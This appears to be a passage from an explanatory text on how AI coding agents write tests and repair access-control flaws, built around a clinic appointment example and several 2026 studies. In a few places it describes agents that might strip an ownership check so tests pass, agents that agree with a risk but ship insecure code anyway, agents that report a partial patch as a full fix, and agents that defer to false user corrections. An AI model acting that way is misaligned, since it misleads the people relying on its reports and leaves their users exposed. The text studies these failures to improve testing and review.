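An agent can write tests as easily as it writes features, and a long list of passing tests looks reassuring. But a model that works out from the code what a test should expect may describe what the code does rather than what somebody wanted. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) cites evidence of this bias in models that are shown faulty code. Given the clinic's original route, a model might write:

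```js
test('logged-in patients can fetch an appointment', async () => {
  const appt = await createAppointment({ patient: patientA })
  const res = await send(patientB, 'GET', `/appointments/${appt.id}`)
  assert.equal(res.status, 200)
})
```

This test passes because B can read A's appointment. If a developer later adds the ownership check, the test fails, and an agent told to make all the tests pass might remove the check.

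*On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis, 2026) measured how often models write tests like this. The researchers took 145 past changes to three scientific and data-processing libraries (SciPy, Qiskit and pandas) and introduced small faults that the projects' own tests didn't catch. A model then wrote tests for each faulty change without seeing the correct version. Between 8% and 17% of its tests required the faulty behaviour, depending on the project, and only 2.4% to 4.8% exposed it. Most of the others passed on both versions or failed on both.

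Much of the problem comes from how test-writing tools select tests. They usually accept a test only if it passes on the current code, and they repair or discard the rest. A test that exposes a fault in the current code has to fail on it, so this rule excludes the tests that reveal faults. Charoosaei and colleagues could count these tests only because they kept the ones that failed.

After several later changes to the project, 83% to 91% of the bad tests still passed on the faulty code and failed on the correct code. When the researchers combined faults from many changes in one copy of a project, the project's own tests detected only 14% to 30% of them. These were artificial faults in calculation and data-handling code, so the percentages may not apply to permission checks. The same problem should still occur there, because a missing ownership check also leaves code that runs normally and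 looks finished.

One way to avoid the bias is to hide the code from whoever writes the tests. In *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (2026), a separate testing agent receives the specification and a list of relevant weaknesses. It writes a feature test and a security test before the coding agent produces anything, and it never sees the code. A small pilot in Ma's *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions* (2026) supports this approach. Five models wrote expected results for ten real bugs from plain-language requirements, and their answers matched the requirements more closely than they matched the program.

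Separation can't supply a rule that the requirements leave out. In one of Wu and colleagues' tasks, Kimi K3 had to rebuild a Java component that imports uploaded files in YAML, a text format for structured data. It wrote 33 checks, one of which exposed a problem with corrupt archives that it then fixed. The component passed all 14 of the researchers' feature tests but failed all four of their security tests, because the model had used a default setting of the YAML library that lets an uploaded file choose which Java classes the program loads. The specification required only that the program parse the file, so more checks of the same kind would not have helped. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol chose the library's safe setting and passed all the tests.

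Agents can usually fix a vulnerability when given a test that exposes it. Guo and colleagues showed agents the security tests their code had failed, without naming the vulnerability. The agents fixed the code without breaking the feature in 85.7% of cases.

The clinic's owner can supply such tests without being a programmer. The owner can give a new session the table of who may read and cancel appointments, and ask the model to write one test per row before it looks at the code. The owner should then run the tests on the current application. If it has only the login check, both of B's tests should fail, and if they pass, the tests need fixing first.

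## Why an accepted correction often leaves the flaw in place

Suppose a patient tells the clinic that she can read other people's appointments by changing the number in the web address. The owner passes the complaint to the coding agent, which replies that this is a serious authorization flaw, edits the code and reports that it has fixed the problem. The owner logs in as patient B, tries to open patient A's appointment and gets an error, but B may still be able to cancel that appointment.

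A model can agree with a correction and still leave the code unchanged. Deng and colleagues saw agents acknowledge a risk and then deliver the insecure code anyway. Even when a model does change the code, it may not fix how the application decides who may do what on every route. The owner in this example has seen the model agree and change the code, but has tested only one request.

### One repaired route out of three

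The clinic now also lets patients reschedule, so three routes handle a single appointment. After the agent's patch, they look like this:

```js
app.get('/appointments/:id', requireAuth, async (req, res) => {
  const appt = await db.appointments.findById(req.params.id)
  if (appt.patientId !== req.user.id) return res.sendStatus(403)  // new
  res.json(appt)
})

app.put('/appointments/:id', requireAuth, async (req, res) => {
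  await db.appointments.update(req.params.id, { date: req.body.date })
  res.sendStatus(204)
})

app.delete('/appointments/:id', requireAuth, async (req, res) => {
  await db.appointments.delete(req.params.id)
  res.sendStatus(204)
})
```

The new line does what the complaint asked for, but it corrects only one of the three routes that had the same flaw. Each route used the number in the address without checking whose appointment it was. The patch's coverage, k/n, is therefore 1/3.

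B can still move or cancel A's appointment by sending the reschedule or cancel request directly. The patch may even make this harder to notice, because B can no longer load the page that shows the appointment. If the "reschedule" and "cancel" buttons are on that page, somebody who clicks through the site as B won't see them and will conclude that the appointment is safe.

A repair of the design would put the ownership check in front of all three routes:

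```js
async function ownAppointment(req, res, next) {
  const appt = await db.appointments.findOne({
    id: req.params.id,
    patientId: req.user.id
  })
  if (!appt) return res.sendStatus(404)
  next()
}

app.use('/appointments/:id', requireAuth, ownAppointment)
```

If the last line comes before the routes, it protects all of them, along with any route somebody later adds below it under the same address.

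| B's request | Before | Agent's patch | Shared check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read A's appointment | allow | deny | deny |
| Reschedule it | allow | allow | deny |
| Cancel it | allow | allow | deny |
| Coverage | 0/3 | 1/3 | 3/3 |

The shared check is riskier to add than an extra line in one route. If doctors open appointments through the same address, the check locks them out, because their IDs never match `patientId`. The extra line seldom breaks anything else, which may be why both models and people settle for it.

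### From 3,588 attempts to 1,925 repairs

Liu and colleagues measured how often attempted repairs fail, using the 46 access-control flaws in BAC-Bench. They gave each model the published description of a flaw, a written account of how to exploit it, and source code. The models had no internet access, so they could not look up the official patch. A repair counted as successful only if it blocked the attack and kept the feature working.

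In the first set-up, eight models saw only the files that the official patch had changed and had to produce a patch in a single reply. In the second, if Git could not apply the patch, the model received Git's error message and could try again up to five times. In the third, the model could also browse the project and ask for any file. Two coding agents, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 and Codex with GPT-5.5, worked in their usual way on the whole project. Every system attempted every flaw three times in each set-up.

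| Set-up | Attempts | Applied and built | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight models, single reply | 1,104 | 602 | 416 (37.68%) |
| Same models, with Git's error messages | 1,104 | 928 | 565 (51.18%) |
| Same models, with error messages and project files | 1,104 | 940 | 729 (66.03%) |
| Two agents | 276 | 265 | 215 (77.90%) |

(The paper gives the repair rates as percentages, from which the counts in the last column follow.)

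Much of the gap between 37.68% and 77.90% has little to do with security. In the single-reply set-up, 45% of the attempts never became running code. A patch must state how many lines each section contains, and Git rejects it if the count is wrong. Qwen3.7-Max wrote a plausible permission check for OpenEMR, a medical records system, but declared 13 lines where there were 16, so Git rejected the whole file.

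Claude Opus 4.8 had the most trouble formatting patches correctly. Only 42% of its single-reply patches applied, and it repaired 30.43% of the flaws. With error messages and project files, it repaired 75.36%, close to the 78.99% that Claude Code achieved with the same model. An owner who uses a coding agent will rarely run into formatting errors, because the agent edits the files itself and detects when an edit fails.

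Among the patches that applied and built, 69% of those from single replies and 81% of those from agents were sound. The remaining failures are more relevant to the clinic because the code changed and the application still ran.

### Where the failed patches went wrong

Across all the set-ups, 2,735 patches applied and built, but 810 of them failed testing. Of these, 588 kept the feature working but did not block the exploit, 169 blocked the exploit but broke the feature, and 53 broke the feature without blocking the exploit. Most failed patches therefore look fine to anyone who uses the application as intended.

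Liu and colleagues examined the 810 failures by asking where a check sits, what it covers, how it works and what it decides. The table gives the share of patches in each group with each fault.

| Fault | Exploit works, feature works (588) | Exploit blocked, feature broken (169) | Exploit works, feature broken (53) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 24% | 9% | 15% |
| Coverage | 46% | 9% | 8% |
| Mechanism | 61% | 56% | 85% |
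| Content | 81% | 72% | 79% |

Most patches that left the exploit open had the wrong rule or no meaningful rule. Nearly half also missed at least one affected operation. The patches that broke the feature were usually in the right place and covered the right operations, but their rule was too strict or their mechanism didn't work.

The percentages in the first group add up to 212, so the average patch had about two faults. The percentages do not show which fault kept the exploit open. If a patch has no ownership check on the cancelling route and an incorrect one on the reading route, fixing only one would still leave a hole.

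A language model assigned these labels. Three doctoral students in cybersecurity independently labelled a sample of 108 patches, and their majority label matched the model's in 96.3% of the decisions. Agreement was lowest (92.6%) for Content, the most common fault, but errors of that size would probably not change the order of the four faults.

The results probably understate how often patches miss related operations. According to the paper's appendix, 32 of the 46 flaws affected a single operation, so only the other 14 could be partly patched. Liu and colleagues also looked for faults only in the 810 patches that failed testing, and counted the other 1,925 as sound on all four questions. If a test tried only one of several affected operations, a patch like the clinic's would have passed and counted as complete.

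### Three convincing patches

The paper prints three failed patches that a reviewer could easily approve. One is Kimi K2.7-Code's patch for the wiki platform XWiki, which looked for a `disabled` property that XWiki does not have. The condition was:

```java
userObject.getIntValue("disabled", 0) == 1
```

This call returns 0 when the property is missing. The property is always missing, so the comparison is false for every account and the check never stops anybody. The patch fails open on a missing setting, much like the JavaScript examples with a built-in fallback value. The official patch did not change the file that defines the real property, so the model's input did not include it.

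DeepSeek-V4 Pro's patch for OpenEMR has a subtler problem. The repair needed to keep front-office and accounting staff away from a patient report, and the model added this at the top of the page:

```php
if (!AclMain::aclCheckCore('patients', 'pat_rep')) {
    die(xlt('Not authorized'));
}
```

The check calls OpenEMR's own permission function with the right permission and in the right place. But both groups of staff already have the `pat_rep` permission, so they pass the check. The official patch also took that permission away from them, in OpenEMR's install and upgrade scripts. A reviewer who read only the page would find nothing wrong, because the mistake is in the stored permissions.

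The same model wrote a correct ownership check for the note-taking application Usememos, in a new function called `Validate`. The code that handles requests to edit a note is in another file and never calls `Validate`. The clinic's agent would have made the same mistake if it had written `ownAppointment` but left out the `app.use` line that attaches it to the routes.

All three patches target the right flaw. A model asked to explain any of them could describe the flaw accurately and point to a check that seems to address it. To find the mistake, a reviewer would have to look up a property name, a table of permissions or a function's callers, none of which appear in the patch.

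### Official patches with similar defects

Human maintainers also write patches like these. When Liu and colleagues ran their tests on the 46 official patches, five failed at least one test. Three of the five, all for Usememos, left the exploit working. One of these three tried to fix the same flaw that DeepSeek-V4 Pro had tried to fix with `Validate`, but put the check in the wrong place. The other two missed part of the vulnerable behaviour, and one of them also called a buggy security function.

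The two defective patches for OpenEMR blocked the attack but shut out legitimate users. One concerned patients who could open each other's appointments by changing a number in the request, as in the clinic. The maintainers made a list of the patient's own appointments and searched it for the requested number. In simplified form:

```php
$found = array_search($eid, $ids);   // a position in the list, or false
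if (!$found) exit();                 // also refuses position 0
```

PHP counts positions from 0 and treats 0 as false in a condition like this one, so a patient who asked for the first appointment in the list got an error. The maintainers corrected this almost two years later by testing for exactly `false`. Gemini 3.5 Flash had avoided the problem by looking up the appointment's owner in the database and comparing it with the logged-in patient.

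The other patch was meant to stop receptionists from viewing and writing prescriptions. It checked for a permission called `prescriptions`, which is only the display name. OpenEMR looks up the permission under the value `rx`, so the patch denied access to everyone, including doctors. About two months later, a user complained, and the maintainers released a fix the next day.

Saltzer and Schroeder expected people to notice wrongful refusals quickly because somebody would complain. That roughly fits the prescriptions but not the appointments, perhaps because a patient who can open their other appointments may not bother to report the one they can't.

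If the remaining 41 official patches are sound, as the paper implies, about 89% of all the official patches passed, compared with 78% of the agents' attempts. Some advantage is expected, because the maintainers knew their own code and its users. But the gap is small enough that any explanation of the failures has to apply to people as well as models.

### Rules and routes outside the code shown

One explanation is that whoever writes the patch has not seen the relevant code. BAC-Bench supports this well, because it had the same models try to fix the same flaws with and without access to the rest of the project.

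The second and third set-ups both returned Git's error messages and produced similar numbers of usable patches, so comparing them shows the effect of access to the project's files. With access, the share of patches that missed an affected operation fell from 16.59% to 5.64%. Faulty mechanisms fell from 27.16% to 11.49%, and wrong rules from 31.57% to 18.30%. Nearly all the improvement was in blocking the attack. The share of attempts that passed the exploit test rose by 15 percentage points, while the share that kept the feature working rose by one point.

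Project access wasn't the only difference in this comparison. The models with access also had up to ten extra turns to explore, which may have helped in themselves. They also lost a hint, since the files in the second set-up had shown them where the official repair was. Kimi K2.7-Code repaired fewer flaws with access than without it (57.97% against 62.32%). But the other seven models improved, and the XWiki patch shows how a missing file can lead directly to a useless check.

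Project access also helped models find related operations that the report had left out. In Apache InLong, a tool for moving data between systems, users could delete other users' data sources. The official patch of April 2023 added a permission check to the code for deleting, stopping and restarting a source. Many of the models' patches also protected `forceDelete`, which deletes every source in a data stream at once, although nobody had asked the models to look for it. Liu and colleagues confirmed that an attacker could exploit the unprotected function, and the maintainers fixed it in June 2026, more than three years after the original patch.

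A model can therefore find unlisted routes, but access to every file doesn't guarantee that it will. Claude Code had access to the whole project, yet 9.02% of its patches missed an affected operation, compared with 3.03% for Codex. The 11 unguarded handlers beside a new API-key check may have had the same cause.

Wrong rules remained the most common fault even with full access, at 14.29% for Claude Code and 11.36% for Codex. Some of the correct rules may have been in files that the agent did not open, and others may not be in any file. For example, the clinic's code does not specify whether a parent may cancel a child's appointment, so an agent could read all of it and still have to guess.

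### Corrections that name a symptom

The clinic reported something B could do but didn't mention the missing ownership rule behind it. A symptom-level repair addresses the reported failure but leaves its cause in place. Liu and colleagues list such repairs among the main patterns they saw in failed patches, but don't count them or give an example.

The descriptions in BAC-Bench mostly read like the clinic's complaint, since each explains how to carry out a particular attack. A narrow description may lead to a narrow patch, but Liu and colleagues did not vary the wording to test this. Testing it would require describing the same flaw to the same model in different ways, for example as "B can read A's appointment" and as "no appointment route checks ownership".

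A much broader correction worked well in a study of login systems. Singh, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Secure LLM Code*, had five set-ups build a small website with registration, login and a private page. The set-ups were Google Antigravity, Cursor, OpenAI's Codex, and GitHub Copilot with two versions of Claude Sonnet. (This is a separate study from the experiment on reviewers led by Singh.)

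The researchers used four prompts. The first only described the site, and the second added that it should be secure. The third included a long list of requirements from the login guidelines of the US standards institute NIST, such as a minimum password length and a limit on failed logins. In the fourth, the researchers gave the model the same list after it had written the code, and asked it to state which items were complete, partly complete or missing, and then to finish the rest.

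The researchers inspected the code by hand and attacked the running sites. All five set-ups scored highest after the self-audit. Three of the controls show how this came about:

| Set-ups with the control, out of five | Basic prompt | "Secure" added | NIST list added | Self-audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locks an account after failed logins | 0 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Ends inactive sessions | 0 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
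| Blocks requests forged by other websites | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

For the first two controls, most of the gain came with the list, before any self-audit. Singh and colleagues conclude that repeated prompting is "strictly required" for comprehensive security. That claim is too strong because their study describes only one attempt per prompt, and Deng and colleagues found that identical attempts often turn out differently. Singh and colleagues also don't make clear which version of the code the models were auditing.

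The models were better at adding controls the list named than at noticing ones it left out. The third control, a secret token in each form, was not on the list. It is the usual defence against forged requests, in which another website makes a logged-in visitor's browser send a command, such as changing their password. The list included only a cookie setting that reduces this risk. Two set-ups still lacked the token after the self-audit, and the number that had it didn't change between the third prompt and the fourth.

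Some of the set-ups still had no multi-factor login after the self-audit, even though it was on the list. However, the guidelines allow a password alone for low-risk sites.

The list probably explains why, in the replays by Deng and colleagues, this self-audit did more than the plain request for a review. The study by Singh and colleagues is weaker evidence about repairing a check that exists but makes the wrong decision, because it mostly scored whether each control was present, and a guard that refuses logged-in users and admits visitors would still count as present.

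For the clinic, the equivalent correction would state the rule instead of the incident. The owner could write that patients may read, reschedule or cancel only their own appointments, and that doctors may do the same for their own patients. The agent should then list every route that handles appointments, say which ones enforce the rule, and fix the others. This gives the agent the policy and a reason to search the rest of the project, which the failed patches in BAC-Bench most often needed.

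### Stopping when the reported exploit stops

An agent may also stop too early. If its task is to make B's request fail, it is finished once that happens, and nothing prompts it to try cancelling.

This cannot explain the 588 patches in BAC-Bench that left the exploit open. Liu and colleagues gave the eight models only Git's error message as feedback and ended the exchange when Git accepted a patch, before anyone had tried the attack. A test result would have shown the models that the exploit still worked.

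Cheng (2026), in *Detect-Repair-Verify for LLM-Generated Code*, did include tests in the process. ChatGPT wrote a course-management website in PHP, JavaScript and Python. ChatGPT-5 then looked for vulnerabilities, wrote a repair plan and a patch, and received the results of feature tests and exploit tests. If any test failed, it could try again, up to four rounds in total. Cheng ran this process on whole projects, on versions of the site built one requirement at a time, and on single files.

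| What the model had to repair | Cases | Repaired in round 1 | Repaired by round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole project | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| One requirement | 15 | 9 | 13 |
| One file | 20 | 17 | 20 |

GLM-5, a model from another company, also repaired all 20 of the single-file cases, 18 of them in the first round.

Seven of the nine requirement and file cases that failed in round 1 succeeded in a later round. This suggests that the test results helped, but Cheng had no comparison group that retried without the results.

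The table may also make narrow repairs look easier than they are. For single files, the model received a known vulnerability, its exploit test and the relevant code. For projects and requirements, it had to find the vulnerabilities first. A whole project also had six to nine vulnerabilities and counted as repaired only if every exploit failed. A model with an independent 90% chance of fixing each of eight flaws would fix all eight only 43% of the time.

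All three cases that Cheng never saw repaired were in PHP. Their exploits had stopped working by the second round, but their features were still broken after the fourth. The usual failure in BAC-Bench was the opposite, a working feature that could still be exploited. Exploit tests in the loop may have pushed the model towards blocking attacks even if that broke features, or the damaged application may have stopped responding to the attacks.

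One of the successes is doubtful for a similar reason. The Python project counts as repaired in round 3, but the results table marks its exploit tests with "errors" in rounds 2 and 3 and doesn't explain the word. If the tests crashed, they did not show that the application blocked the attack.

No exploit in the study that had stopped working started working again in a later round, which offers some reassurance about repeated revision. But each case had at most four rounds, and the tests repeated the same attacks each time, so they would have missed new flaws, as well as old flaws on routes that no test covered. Cheng suspects that models working on a whole project are more likely to patch symptoms. The tests cannot confirm this, because they count a repair as a success if it stops every listed exploit, even when the underlying flaw remains.

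Stopping too early is therefore a plausible explanation for patches like the clinic's, but neither study measures it. An experiment could measure it by giving an agent the exploit test that covers reading, letting it work until that test passes, and then running hidden tests for rescheduling and cancelling.

### Deferring to the user

The agent in the clinic example agreed with the complaint at once, but perhaps it would have agreed with any complaint. A model that defers to its user might accept a correction because the user made it, change whatever the user mentioned, and report success without working out what had gone wrong.

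This is a hypothesis, and the three studies cannot test it. BAC-Bench uses established open-source applications and written advisories. The models had not written the code, had no earlier answer to defend or abandon, and received only true reports. In Cheng's study, models from the same family wrote and repaired the code, but the repairs were made in response to test results rather than a person's opinion. Singh and colleagues asked models to audit their own code, but against a list of genuine requirements.

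Deference would also explain only part of what happened at the clinic. It could account for the quick agreement, but a model can agree too readily and still search the whole project for related routes. The patch stopped at one route, so the model must also have treated the user's words as the limits of the task. That could happen without deference, as when the agents in the replays by Deng and colleagues followed detailed technical prompts literally.

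False corrections would help separate these possibilities. Once the clinic has the shared ownership check, the owner could falsely tell the agent that B can still cancel A's appointment. An agent that defers would apologize and edit code that already works, perhaps weakening it. An agent that checks would send the cancellation request as B, report that the server refused it, and ask how the owner reached that conclusion.
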